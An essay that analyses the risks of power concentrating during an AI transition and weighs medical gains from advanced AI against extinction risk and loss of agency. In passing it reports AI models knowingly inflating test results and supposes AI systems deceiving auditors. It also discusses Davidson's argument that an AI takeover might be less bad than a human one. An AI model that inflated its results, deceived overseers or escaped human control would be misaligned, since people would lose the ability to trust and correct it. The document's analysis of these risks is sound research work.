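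MacAskill estimates that the variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century. Suppose, for example, that the future will be worth either 0.9 or 0.1 a year, with equal chances. If the variance fell by a third, a well-informed observer in 2100 could put the odds at about 79 to 21 one way or the other. This would be a large change for a single century, but it would still leave a lot undecided. The estimate is MacAskill's personal judgement, and he says he is not confident that the events behind it will happen.

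A fall in variance also measures how much becomes settled, but people may still be unable to influence the outcome. A coin toss settles a question completely, but nobody can make the better result more likely. To answer Tarsney and Thorstad fully, MacAskill needs to identify particular actions that make a good outcome more likely and give reasons to think it will last.

### Keeping options open

When the long-run numbers are this uncertain, it can be better to avoid irreversible choices until we know more. Suppose a government could permanently hand its constitution over to AI guardians. This would be worth 0.9 a year if the constitution is good and 0.2 if it has a serious flaw, with equal chances. Keeping the present system would be worth 0.6. Handing over now gives 0.55 on average, so the government should keep what it has. But if ten years of study would reveal whether the flaw exists,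 the government could adopt the guardians only if the constitution is good, which raises the average to 0.75. The extra 0.15 is the option value of waiting, and the value lost during a brief delay is very small compared with the value of a long future.

Waiting works only if people learn something and nobody else acts first. If there is a 25 per cent chance that a rival seizes power during the study and leaves everyone with 0.1 a year, the average falls to about 0.59. Waiting is then slightly worse than committing to the present system, if committing would have kept the rival out. This is a common argument for entrenching power quickly, and a group that wants power for itself can exaggerate the threat.

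It also matters who can choose among possible futures. A dictator could keep all of them open and still leave the public unable to choose. MacAskill acknowledges that a dictator might reflect carefully or later give up power, but he thinks both are less likely when nobody can make the dictator listen to opposing views.

### Choosing what works in many scenarios

Thorstad notes that risk analysts who advise on very long-term dangers increasingly list the possible risks and plan for them without estimating how likely each one is. A simple version is to compare how each policy would do in several scenarios. The values here are invented.

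| Policy | Executives try to seize power | Officials try to seize power | Nobody tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government runs the leading AI project | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| No oversight | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Several independent auditors | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Independent auditors are not the best option in any scenario, but they never score more than 0.2 below the best one. The government project can fall short by 0.5 and no oversight by 0.6, so someone with no idea which scenario is coming could reasonably choose the auditors. The government project beats the auditors on average only if an attempt by executives is more than twice as likely as one by officials. People who disagree about these two options can debate that likelihood, which is easier than debating the value of the next million years.

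This method is weak because its answer depends on which scenarios people think of. For example, if AI systems learned to deceive all the auditors and everyone still trusted the audits, the auditors might be the worst choice. Someone also has to fill in the values, and a company or ministry could choose numbers that favour its own plan. A policy that avoids disaster in every scenario may also give up a large benefit in the most likely one.

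### Watching for signs that control is narrowing

People can also wait for evidence before taking burdensome measures, but only if signs appear while they can still respond. If MacAskill is right about lock-in escape velocity, the important signs may come early and look ordinary.

| What to watch | Warning sign | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The number of people a leader needs to carry out an illegal order | Machines replace most of them | Human officials sometimes obey illegal orders too |
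| The share of state revenue that comes from AI companies | It approaches the 30 per cent that Norway gets from oil | Strong institutions may cope, as Norway's have |
| The time between a company's first use of a model and outside tests of it | It grows from weeks to many months | The company may be holding back a dangerous model for good reasons |
| How long a ministry would need to work without its AI provider | It grows from weeks to years | Some dependence is harmless, like dependence on electricity |
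| Whether leaders accept defeat in elections and courts | They begin to ignore rulings | By then it may be too late to respond |

False alarms would be common. Suppose one country in 50 is losing control to a small group, and an indicator detects 90 per cent of these cases but also gives a warning in 10 per cent of the others. A country that sets off the indicator has only about a 16 per cent chance of being one of these cases. If a second, independent and equally accurate indicator also gives a warning, the chance rises to about 62 per cent. But real indicators are rarely independent. Rapid automation, for example, could set off several of them in a country that remains democratic.

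The people being watched may also control the information. METR, for instance, could assess Anthropic only because the company gave it access, and much of the best evidence stayed secret. A government or company that planned to keep power could refuse such access or meet the targets only on paper. A ministry might keep a hundred officials to show that humans remain in charge, but have them approve whatever the AI recommends.

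Someone also has to act on the warnings, so parliaments could decide in advance what each one triggers. For instance, a ministry that fails a yearly test of working for a month without AI could be required to rehire staff. Such a rule is easier to pass before anyone knows which minister it will embarrass. But it only works while courts can enforce it, and if a country waits for the last sign in the table, they may no longer be able to.

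## Whether a future decided by a few would be worse

The case for preventing rule by a few depends on the claim that such rule would make the future worse. A few rulers might make worse decisions than a society that shares power. It might also be wrong for them to decide for everyone else, even if they decide well, if people have a right to govern themselves. Only the second objection applies to a wise dictator, so someone who cares only about results should be content with one.

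MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, considers only results. He leaves open whether a great future also has to come about through a just process.

### Who would end up in charge

People who seize power are unlikely to be typical. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson expects many of them to have the "dark triad" traits of narcissism, psychopathy and a readiness to manipulate others. These traits could be rare among leaders but common among those who take over. Suppose 5 per cent of the people with a chance to seize a state are ruthless, and ruthless people are 20 times as likely as the others to try. If both groups' attempts succeed equally often, about 51 per cent of those who seize power will be ruthless.

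This argument applies best to coups. If power narrowed because every ministry rented its AI from the same two companies, the people running those companies would be in charge. They would probably be ambitious, but nothing would have selected them for a willingness to break the law. 80,000 Hours also suggests that someone might take power reluctantly, to stop a race to build unsafe AI. That is possible, but a ruthless person would claim the same motive.

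Decent rulers might also get worse. Once their power is secure, they lose nothing by ignoring other people's interests when those are inconvenient. The Khmer Rouge, a small group with unchecked power, killed about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979.

Rulers who could never lose power would have less reason to be cruel, because autocrats censor and torture people partly to protect their own position. Davidson similarly argues that selfish people often behave badly because they gain something by it. This is a good reason not to assume that permanent rule would look like the worst dictatorships of the past. But secure rulers could still be cruel out of spite, revenge or fanaticism, and rulers who were still eliminating rivals would still have reason to censor and torture people.

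Rulers could also do great harm through honest moral mistakes. When many people have power, some will question accepted views, and their disagreement may lead others to reconsider. A small group could impose its present opinions without ever having to defend them. 80,000 Hours asks us to imagine the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians as permanent policy. It accepts that a conscientious ruler might reflect more than a distracted electorate, but that ruler would draw on a much narrower range of experience.

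### Why a pleasant future might fall far short

Even a decent ruler with ordinary opinions might not be good enough. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who are free to live as they like, with no war and a restored natural world. Most of us would be delighted with it, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think it might still achieve only a small fraction of what was possible.

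Moorhouse and MacAskill measure a future's value with gambles. A future is worth half as much as the best one we could feasibly reach if it is exactly as good as a 50–50 gamble between that best future and extinction. If common-sense utopia is worth less than half as much as the best future, the gamble is better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. Many people will find that hard to believe, and Moorhouse and MacAskill say it isn't obvious to them either.

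Their main reason is that one serious flaw might ruin an otherwise excellent future. For example, digital minds could eventually far outnumber people, and a society might own them and use them as it pleases when they deserve much better. Or it might fill the galaxy with "happiness machines" that feel constant bliss but have no friendships, knowledge or freedom. That would be close to ideal if pleasant experience is all that matters, but a terrible waste if it isn't. The people making such mistakes might not notice them, just as many past societies saw nothing wrong with slavery.

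As an illustration, Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the value of the future as several factors multiplied together. With five factors each at 0.9 out of 1, the future scores 0.59. If one factor drops to 0.1, the score falls to 0.07, even though the factors' average is still 0.74. If each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the expected score is only about 0.03.

The result depends on multiplying the factors. Averaging them would give the flawed future a score of 0.74 and let a society make up for one failure with successes elsewhere. Multiplication seems right for some combinations, since a vast population adds nothing good if its members' lives are worthless. It is less clear that a happy and free society loses nearly all its value if it lacks variety.

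On some moral views, scale matters too, because twice the resources can produce twice the value. We could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so on these views an ideal civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. But on the same views, a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people would take that as a reason to reject these views.

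Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that views with an upper limit on value are mostly demanding as well. On one natural version, which adds up good and bad things separately, using one part in 10²² of all resources for bad things would lose more than half the value. A reply in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* adds that a future with a tiny fraction of the possible value need not be barren. Our own world, with all its harm and pain removed, might be such a future.

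A democracy could miss such a narrow target as easily as a dictator could, so the argument counts against rule by a few only if a society that shares power is more likely to hit it.

### Would rulers work out what is best?

Who ruled would hardly matter if anyone who thought hard enough, with help from superintelligent advisers, reached the same correct moral view and acted on it. Even a global dictator would then have a good chance of producing a great future. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025) reports that a surprising number of early readers believed this.

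MacAskill and Moorhouse think people with different values are unlikely to end up pursuing the same goals, whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, they might seem so strange that a ruler would not want to act on them, or would avoid learning them, much as people avoid lectures about giving to charity. If there are none, there is little reason to expect people who start with different values to end up with exactly the same ones.

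People agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom, perhaps because these help with almost any goal. Once everyone has plenty of them, people have to decide what to use them for, and they are likely to disagree about that. Rulers might also limit the advice they hear. Politicians today tend to choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it rather than whether it is mistaken.

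Great wealth might make rulers more generous, since most people want only so much for themselves. The present evidence for this is weak. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income. Some may plan to give more later, but others may find more things to want.

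### A bargain that a sole ruler has no reason to make

MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about trade between people with different values. If groups care most about different things, trade can give each of them most of what it wants.

Two hypothetical groups have equal shares of 100 star systems, 10 near Earth and 90 far away. The Settlers want to live close to home, so they value a nearby system at 9 points and a distant one at a ninth of a point. The Expanders want as many happy lives as possible and don't care where, so they value every system at 1 point. Controlling all 100 systems would be worth 100 points to either group.

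| Arrangement | Value to the Settlers | Value to the Expanders |
|---|---|---|
| Each group keeps 5 nearby and 45 distant systems | 50 | 50 |
| The Settlers take the nearby systems and the Expanders take the distant ones | 90 | 90 |
| A Settler rules alone | 100 | 0 |
| An Expander rules alone | 0 | 100 |

The trade raises both groups from 50 points to 90. A Settler who ruled alone would lose 10 points by giving up the distant systems, and the Expanders would have nothing to offer in return. Only a ruler who already cared about the Expanders' values, or doubted his own, would give the systems up.

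Suppose each group has an even chance of holding the right values. A sole ruler chosen by coin toss would produce 50 points on average, while the trade guarantees 90. Dividing the systems without trading also produces 50, so sharing power improves the expected result here only because it makes the trade possible.

A small minority can do well from such trades. If the Expanders began with a single nearby system, they could trade it for 80 distant ones, and the Settlers would still gain slightly. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore think trade might produce a great future even if only a minority, perhaps as small as one person in a million, had the right values and wanted to act on them.

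But trade doesn't always help. If both groups valued every system equally and wanted to use it in incompatible ways, neither would gain from trading. Two religions that worship different gods might find less to trade with each other than either would with environmentalists. A majority could also ban whatever a minority valued most.

Threats are a more serious danger. A group that doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless another group hands over some of its resources. If bad things count for more than good ones, carrying out even a few such threats could destroy much of the future's value. MacAskill and Moorhouse are not sure that a legal system that reliably prevented such threats would be stable or acceptable to everyone. Concentrated power has an advantage here, because a sole ruler would have nobody to threaten.

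They still count concentrated power as an obstacle to trade, because a small group is less likely to include anyone with the right values. MacAskill also sees no reason why people with the right values would be better at winning a contest of force.

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that someone sure of their own values should seek as much power as possible. They accept that there would be an argument for doing so if people's values never converged, but they think one person could do more good in a world where values do converge, by making it more likely that everyone gets there. In their example, someone who starts with a billionth of the world's power and increases it a hundredfold makes the future better by only about one part in a million.

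### When one authority could be safer

Dispersed power also has more immediate dangers. Competing AI developers may neglect safety to stay ahead, and rival countries may go to war. 80,000 Hours accepts that a single developer would have no competitor to race against, that a single dominant country would remove the risk of war between great powers, and that fewer people could misuse dangerous technology if only one group had it.

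The last of these points could matter most if some future weapon is easy to make. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Making a nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, but Bostrom imagines that it had required only glass, metal and a battery. Governments could hardly have banned those materials in time, and keeping the method secret would have meant closing physics departments without explaining why. Sooner or later someone would have published the method, and a few people would have used it.

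Bostrom hypothesises that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world is governed very differently. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. At present, states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no institution can reliably settle conflicts between states over vital interests, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

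Very few people seeking to cause a catastrophe would be enough to make one likely. Suppose one person in 100 million wants to cause one, which makes 80 people worldwide, and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of succeeding. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 55 per cent a year. If the police stopped 99 per cent of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, the chance would fall to 0.8 per cent a year, but it would still be about 55 per cent over a century. This is why Bostrom thinks a general defence would need constant worldwide surveillance.

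He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. If it is true, the world needs much stronger policing and global government, but a few people don't have to control either, since a democratic world federation could run both. But surveillance strong enough to stop every terrorist could also stop every opposition movement, so whoever ran it would be well placed to take over. More limited measures could reduce some of the danger with less risk to freedom. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed a machine for it.

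The worse rule by a few would be, the greater the risk of extinction needed to justify it. Suppose extinction is worth 0, a future with shared power is worth 0.8 if it avoids extinction, and rule by a few would remove the risk of extinction but produce a future worth 0.4. Rule by a few is then better only if the risk under shared power is above 50 per cent. If it would produce a future worth 0.7, the threshold falls to 12.5 per cent. People can therefore favour concentrating power either because they expect the rulers to be benevolent or because they think weapons will be easy to make.

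Both thresholds assume a safe transition to rule by a few. 80,000 Hours points out that the struggle for control could make races and wars *more* likely, because every power would fear losing permanently. It also thinks regulation, international agreements and better alignment could reduce the same risks without a dictatorship.

Material plenty is a weaker argument for concentrating power. AI might make everyone richer than today's billionaires if the rulers allowed it, but that wealth would come from the technology, so a society that shared power could have it too.

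### Would AI rulers be worse?

Davidson leans towards thinking that rule by AI would be less bad than rule by a person or small group, so he questions some people's willingness to accept narrow human control to prevent an AI takeover. Forethought describes his comparison as a rough research note.

Davidson expects a typical AI system to meet human moral standards better than a typical person does, because the two acquire their values differently. He argues that evolution often rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, while developers reward AI systems for being honest and helpful. Developers can also watch AI systems much more closely than a society can watch its members.

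An AI system that took over wouldn't be a typical one. The takeover would suggest that its training had failed, and AI values could vary more widely than human ones, with much worse extremes. Davidson replies that developers train AI both to accept human control and to have good values, and that training could fail at the first but mostly succeed at the second. A human takeover would probably select for people with dark triad traits. Even an AI with very strange goals would be less likely than a person to want revenge or enjoy cruelty. It would also be less likely to make a disastrous mistake, although a human ruler could avoid many mistakes by taking AI advice.

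Davidson admits that his optimism is based on the AI of early 2025. Later systems might spend most of their training on automated tasks that reward success rather than kindness. Models in Epoch AI's research test have since knowingly inflated their results, which gives this worry some support. Inflating results is far from having worthless values, but it weakens the claim that developers reliably reward honesty. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, recalls that earlier discussions among researchers concluded the opposite, that human takeover is probably better in expectation.

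Neither view has much evidence, because nobody has observed either kind of takeover. Davidson's comparison is most useful as a warning against assuming that any human ruler would be better than any AI.

### The kind master

In the tradition that the philosopher Philip Pettit draws from ancient Rome, people are unfree even under a ruler who is wise and generous, listens to everyone and never abuses his power. Speaking to Persuasion, Pettit recalls the Roman image of a slave with a kind and gentle master. The slave might do whatever he liked all day, but only because his master let him. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, therefore defines freedom as non-domination, which means not being subject to the will of another, "even a benevolent other".

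In Pettit's account of domination (*Domination and Subordination*, 2026), people interfere with your choice if they remove one of your options, replace it with a different one, mislead you about it or credibly threaten to do any of these things. They dominate you if they *could* interfere more or less at will, even if they never do. For example, an employer who could fire you for criticising the government might let you speak freely, but you would still be speaking with your employer's permission.

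Pettit argues that people need enough security in their basic liberties, such as speaking, moving home and managing their own affairs, to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. He doesn't ask for complete protection from everyone else, which nobody can have. People under a ruler with an obedient machine army and no courts above him would lack even this limited security, however kind he was.

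Pettit's account also covers hidden control. In 80,000 Hours' story about Apex AI, executives quietly steer the government while the public believes nothing is wrong. Pettit would say the public is still dominated. The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks the greater wrong is subordination, or being another person's inferior. As Pettit reads him, someone is subordinated only if the difference in power shows in the relationship, for instance because the stronger person uses the power or the weaker one submits to it. If the executives kept their influence completely hidden, the public might be dominated without being subordinated.

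Pettit's account of domination doesn't cover every loss of agency, though. He holds that people can dominate others only if they know they have the power to interfere. If firms and ministries automated until nobody was directing them, the public might lose all control over its future without anyone dominating it.

A master who never interferes might still change his mind, but that is a worry about results. If we could be certain that he never would, someone who thinks only welfare matters would say that the slave loses nothing by having a master.

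In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick challenged the idea that only experience matters by imagining an "experience machine" that could make you feel you were writing a great novel or making friends while you floated in a tank. He thought most of us would refuse to plug in for life, because we want to actually do these things and not just experience doing them. Similarly, people might want to govern themselves and not just enjoy the results of good government.

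Defenders of welfare can reply that people refuse the machine because they fear it will break, or because they are attached to the lives they already have. The comparison with government is also imperfect, because people under a kind ruler could still write real novels and make real friends. They would lose only their part in collective decisions, which is very small in a country of 100 million voters. The thought experiment therefore supports freedom in private life more than it supports a share in political power.

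Whether a future decided by a few would be worse depends largely on what welfare includes. If welfare is only pleasant experience, people lose nothing under a perfect ruler. If it means getting what you want, people who want a say are worse off without one, and surveys could help show how much they would give up to have it. If it includes goods such as autonomy whether or not people want them, even contented subjects lose something.

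AI could also give people non-domination without self-government. Suppose the kind ruler has AI systems enforce a fair constitution that nobody, including him, can ever change. He can no longer interfere at will, so he is no longer a master in Pettit's sense, but the public still can't revise the rules it lives under. This arrangement should satisfy people who object to him only as a master, but not those who value agency.

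### Would several hundred rulers be different from one?

Several hundred rulers would be much more likely than one to include someone with an uncommon moral view. If a share p of the population holds the view and n rulers are drawn at random, the chance that at least one of them holds it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Number of rulers | View held by 1 in 100 | View held by 1 in 10,000 | View held by 1 in a million |
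|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 300 | 95% | 3% | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 63% | 1% |

Three hundred rulers chosen at random would probably include someone with a view held by one person in a hundred, but almost certainly no one with a view held by one in a million. Actual rulers would not be a random sample, and three hundred executives and officials from the same few institutions might think so alike that they represented no more views than ten people chosen at random.

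Having a representative among the decision-makers is also not enough. In the star-system example, the Expanders could trade because they owned something the Settlers wanted. If the 300 decided everything by majority vote, one dissenter might get nothing. If each instead controlled a separate share of the resources, the dissenter could bargain, and the result might be much better than under one ruler.

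The 300 rulers could also check one another's worst impulses, but their number might shrink. Unless binding rules stopped them, they could shut one another out, as allied countries might after shutting out their rivals.

The difference in freedom would be smaller for everyone outside the group. Pettit accepts that a group can dominate people just as an individual can, and a person owned by 300 people would still be a slave. Kolodny's account is slightly more favourable to large groups, because he thinks a person can be inferior only to another person, not to a collective. But each of the 300 would still have far more power than any ordinary citizen.

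A ruling group could also grow. Britain's elite extended the vote several times in the nineteenth century, partly because it feared revolution. Three hundred people protected by obedient machines would have less to fear, so they would probably share power only if they thought they should.

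## How to weigh medical advances against the loss of agency

Someone dying of cancer could reasonably accept a worse government in exchange for a cure. If advanced AI would bring that cure years sooner, then slowing AI down to keep power shared would harm people who need it in the meantime, mostly the old and the sick. This harm matters most on a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist whatever we choose, so that better lives in the year 3000 can't make up for a patient's death in 2030.

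### What medicine could gain

In 2024 Dario Amodei predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI would fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic and used to work in biology. By powerful AI he means millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can direct laboratory experiments. He thinks it could prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cut cancer deaths by 95 per cent or more, prevent Alzheimer's, cure most mental illness and double the human lifespan to about 150 years.

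Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as CRISPR gene editing or mRNA vaccines, drives more than half of all progress in biology. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many discoveries also come later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but it took them another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei therefore thinks that a huge number of AIs that are talented at research could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

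Without such medical advances, 170,000 people die each day from disease, ageing and other causes, according to Bostrom (2026) in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. That is about 62 million a year. Even the best medicine would not prevent all of these deaths, and it would take time to reach everyone. But a delay of a few years could plausibly lead to more deaths than any war in history.

Amodei doesn't expect a century of progress in a single year, because cells and animals take time to grow and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. Clinical trials also take years. He attributes much of that time to drugs that barely work, since only a large study can detect a small benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thinks drugs that work very well could realistically take about a year each. Drugs against ageing would be harder to test, because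 ageing takes decades and researchers don't yet have a reliable early measure of it.

These predictions are educated guesses, as Amodei says, and he runs a company that would profit from the technology. But the argument holds even if some of them don't come true. Curing half of all cancers ten years early would still be an enormous benefit.

### What AI had done by late 2026

AI's clearest medical results so far are in diagnosis. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of a system in which several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36 per cent for doctors who could look things up. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent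 and the doctors 47 per cent.

The comparison somewhat overstates the AI's advantage. The doctors were general practitioners and general internists, while a real hospital would normally send its hardest cases to specialists, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 points out in *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026). EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that a simulation can't show whether patients end up healthier. An earlier study was closer to ordinary practice. Researchers in Boston gave an OpenAI model the records of actual emergency patients, among other tests, and it matched the doctors and often did better, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients* (2026).

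Both studies are good evidence that AI can reason about medicine, but they provide little evidence about whether people could live to 150. A better diagnosis helps only if a treatment exists, and nobody has a treatment for ageing.

### How much risk would longer lives justify?

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that without superintelligence, people alive today would live another 40 years on average, which is roughly world life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He also assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's annual risk of death at about 0.07 per cent, as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. People would then live about another 1,400 years on average.

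Let x be the chance that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone. Launching raises average life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x has to be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

The threshold depends on how much medicine improves. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people could expect to live 60 more years instead of 40, the threshold would be 33 per cent. If it added 75 years, roughly a doubling of the lifespan, the threshold would be about 65 per cent.

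Bostrom's formula shows only when launching raises average life expectancy, and he isn't recommending a gamble with a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone. People may reasonably care about more than the average. As he notes, few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, even though it wouldn't change their life expectancy. The formula also compares launching now with never launching, but the more realistic choice is how long to wait.

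### How long to wait

Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people go on dying in the meantime. In Bostrom's basic model, the risk starts at p₀ and falls at a steady rate r. People die at a rate m₀ of 1/40 a year before the launch and m₁ of 1/1,400 a year after a successful one. The delay that gives the highest life expectancy is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If this result is negative, launching at once is best under the model. The table shows the best delay for several starting risks and rates of safety progress.

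| Chance that launching now kills everyone | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 5% a year | Risk falls 20% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | Launch now | 3.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 8.8 years | 7.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 18.0 years | 9.4 years | 4.6 years |

The best delay is short when safety improves very slowly, because waiting is then nearly useless, and also when it improves very fast, because most of the danger is soon gone. Long delays make sense only when safety improves at a moderate rate and the starting risk is high.

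In the model, launching can be the best choice even when the risk is high. If the risk falls by 5 per cent a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches 32 per cent, whether it started at 50 or 80 per cent. Waiting another year at that point would reduce the risk by less than two percentage points, while about 2.5 per cent of people would die before they could benefit.

Bostrom then makes the model more realistic. The best delay gets longer if people care less about distant years, or if each extra year of life matters less to them the more years they already have. It usually gets shorter if they expect life to be much better after the launch. He also expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, because researchers can then study the real system instead of guessing about it. In many of his scenarios, the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to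 develop AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely.

If researchers can test the system during the pause, the best launch date depends on the results. They should launch early if it keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. Testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

### Why longer lives justify more risk than wealth

The economist Chad Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, counts wealth as well as years of life. In his model, AI raises the growth of consumption from 2 to 10 per cent a year but first carries a one-off risk of killing everyone. Society should use the AI only if this risk is below a cutoff:

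cutoff = 1 − (welfare without AI / welfare with AI)

Jones finds that the cutoff depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which he measures with a number γ (gamma). When γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption always adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is 2 or more, each doubling adds less than the one before, and the well-being that consumption can provide has a limit.

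| γ | Cutoff with faster growth only | Cutoff with unlimited consumption at once | Cutoff with faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If γ is 2, halving the death rate raises the tolerable risk from 4.9 to 29.0 per cent, while unlimited consumption raises it only to 7.1 per cent. Jones starts from estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about six times a year's consumption. On those figures, raising an average American's consumption to infinity would increase well-being by only about a sixth. Longer lives don't run into this limit. Jones describes lower mortality and existential risk as "in the same units", and each extra year of life adds another year of well-being.

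Material plenty therefore does little to justify a large gamble, unless γ is close to 1. Medical advances could justify a much larger one, but Jones's example assumes a very large benefit, with life expectancy doubling from 100 to 200 years.

### Adding the loss of agency

In both models, AI either kills everyone or makes the survivors better off, and neither includes the possibility that it leaves a few people in charge. Bostrom's formula is easy to extend, though he doesn't do so himself. The extension here uses invented numbers. Suppose half of all successful launches end in rule by a few, and let w be the value of a year of life under that rule. An ordinary year today is worth 1, and a year that is no better than being dead is worth 0. Launching now is then better than never launching if

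(1 − x) × 1,400 × (0.5 + 0.5w) > 40

The last column of the table assumes a launch with no risk of extinction. It shows how much the chance of rule by a few would have to fall to justify waiting one more year.

| Value of a year under rule by a few (w) | Highest tolerable risk of extinction | Fall in the chance of rule by a few that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 97% | 11 percentage points |
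| 0.2 | 95% | 1.8 points |
| 0 | 94% | 1.2 points |
| −0.5 | 89% | 0.4 points |
| −0.9 | 43% | 0.03 points |

Even if rule by a few destroys four-fifths of the value of life, the tolerable risk of extinction falls only from 97 to 95 per cent. It drops sharply only when life under the rulers is far worse than death. If the value of that life is below about −0.94, where death is 0, launching is worse than never launching, even with no risk of extinction.

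The threshold barely moves because 1,400 years is so much longer than 40, so this result doesn't show that agency hardly matters. With w = 0.2, a life of 1,400 years counts for as much as 280 ordinary years, and adding up life-years makes it seven times as good as 40 years in a free society. Many people would reject that comparison, but under this method they can only express that by setting w very low.

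Comparing a launch with never launching also hides most of the loss from rule by a few. When w is 0.2, the prospect of such rule removes 40 per cent of the expected benefit of a successful launch. Launching is still better than never launching, but the loss should matter to anyone who could wait and launch under better conditions. If five years' work on courts, audits and treaties cut the chance of rule by a few from 50 to 40 per cent, the delay would be worthwhile even on a view that counts only people alive today.

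Delaying AI could also help a few people take control. Bostrom warns that a pause with an exemption for national security could push AI development into secretive military projects, and that enforcing a worldwide ban could require a powerful control apparatus. If a pause made rule by a few more likely, people would die waiting for medical advances while the risk of losing agency grew.

The extension also assumes that the rule lasts for people's whole lives. If it ended after about 12 years, as past dictatorships have on average, it would take up less than 1 per cent of the remaining years of someone with 1,400 years ahead. But the same medicine could also keep the rulers alive, which would make their rule somewhat more likely to last.

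### What people would give up for democracy

A value of 0.2 is only an assumption, but surveys can give some idea of what people would choose. In *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes* (2023), Alicia Adserà, Andreu Arenas and Carles Boix asked people in Brazil, France and the United States to choose between imaginary societies that differed in features such as income, health insurance and whether they were democratic. On average, people would give up democracy only if their own income at least tripled.

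Jones's model can convert that price into a rough value for w. If γ is 1 and life today has a value of 6, tripling someone's income adds about 1.1. Losing democracy must therefore subtract at least 1.1, so life without it is worth at most about 82 per cent of life with it. If γ is 2, the figure is at most 89 per cent.

These figures are close to the top row of the table, where a year's delay is worthwhile only if it makes rule by a few about 11 percentage points less likely, which is a demanding condition. This suggests that someone who puts w near 0.2 must expect the rulers to treat people badly, not just deny them a vote.

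However, the survey probably understates what people would lose. It specified the other features of each society, so respondents were valuing democracy itself, not the danger that rulers with no opposition would later take away their income or health care. They were also presumably imagining an ordinary dictatorship, which might fall one day, rather than one that could last for centuries. And because the choices were hypothetical, people may have overstated or understated what they would really give up.

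An average preference also doesn't determine what anyone may impose on people who disagree. Even if most people would sell their vote for three times their income, a government would wrong those who refused if it sold their votes for them.

### Who counts and who agreed

Counting future people changes the answer. In the earlier example of a civilisation that lasts a million years and whose average year is worth 0.8, delaying everything by a year would lose 0.7 value-years, while immediate extinction would lose 800,000. A year's delay would therefore be worthwhile if it reduced the probability of extinction by one in a million. Someone who counts future people equally should accept very long delays if they make AI safer.

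Bostrom doesn't dispute this. His earlier work made a similar argument, and he leaves the interests of future generations for a separate analysis. In discussion of the paper, he has said that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as a whole, but thinks it could be one part of a more complex view and is worth working out by itself. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it means the results don't determine what someone who cares about future people should do.

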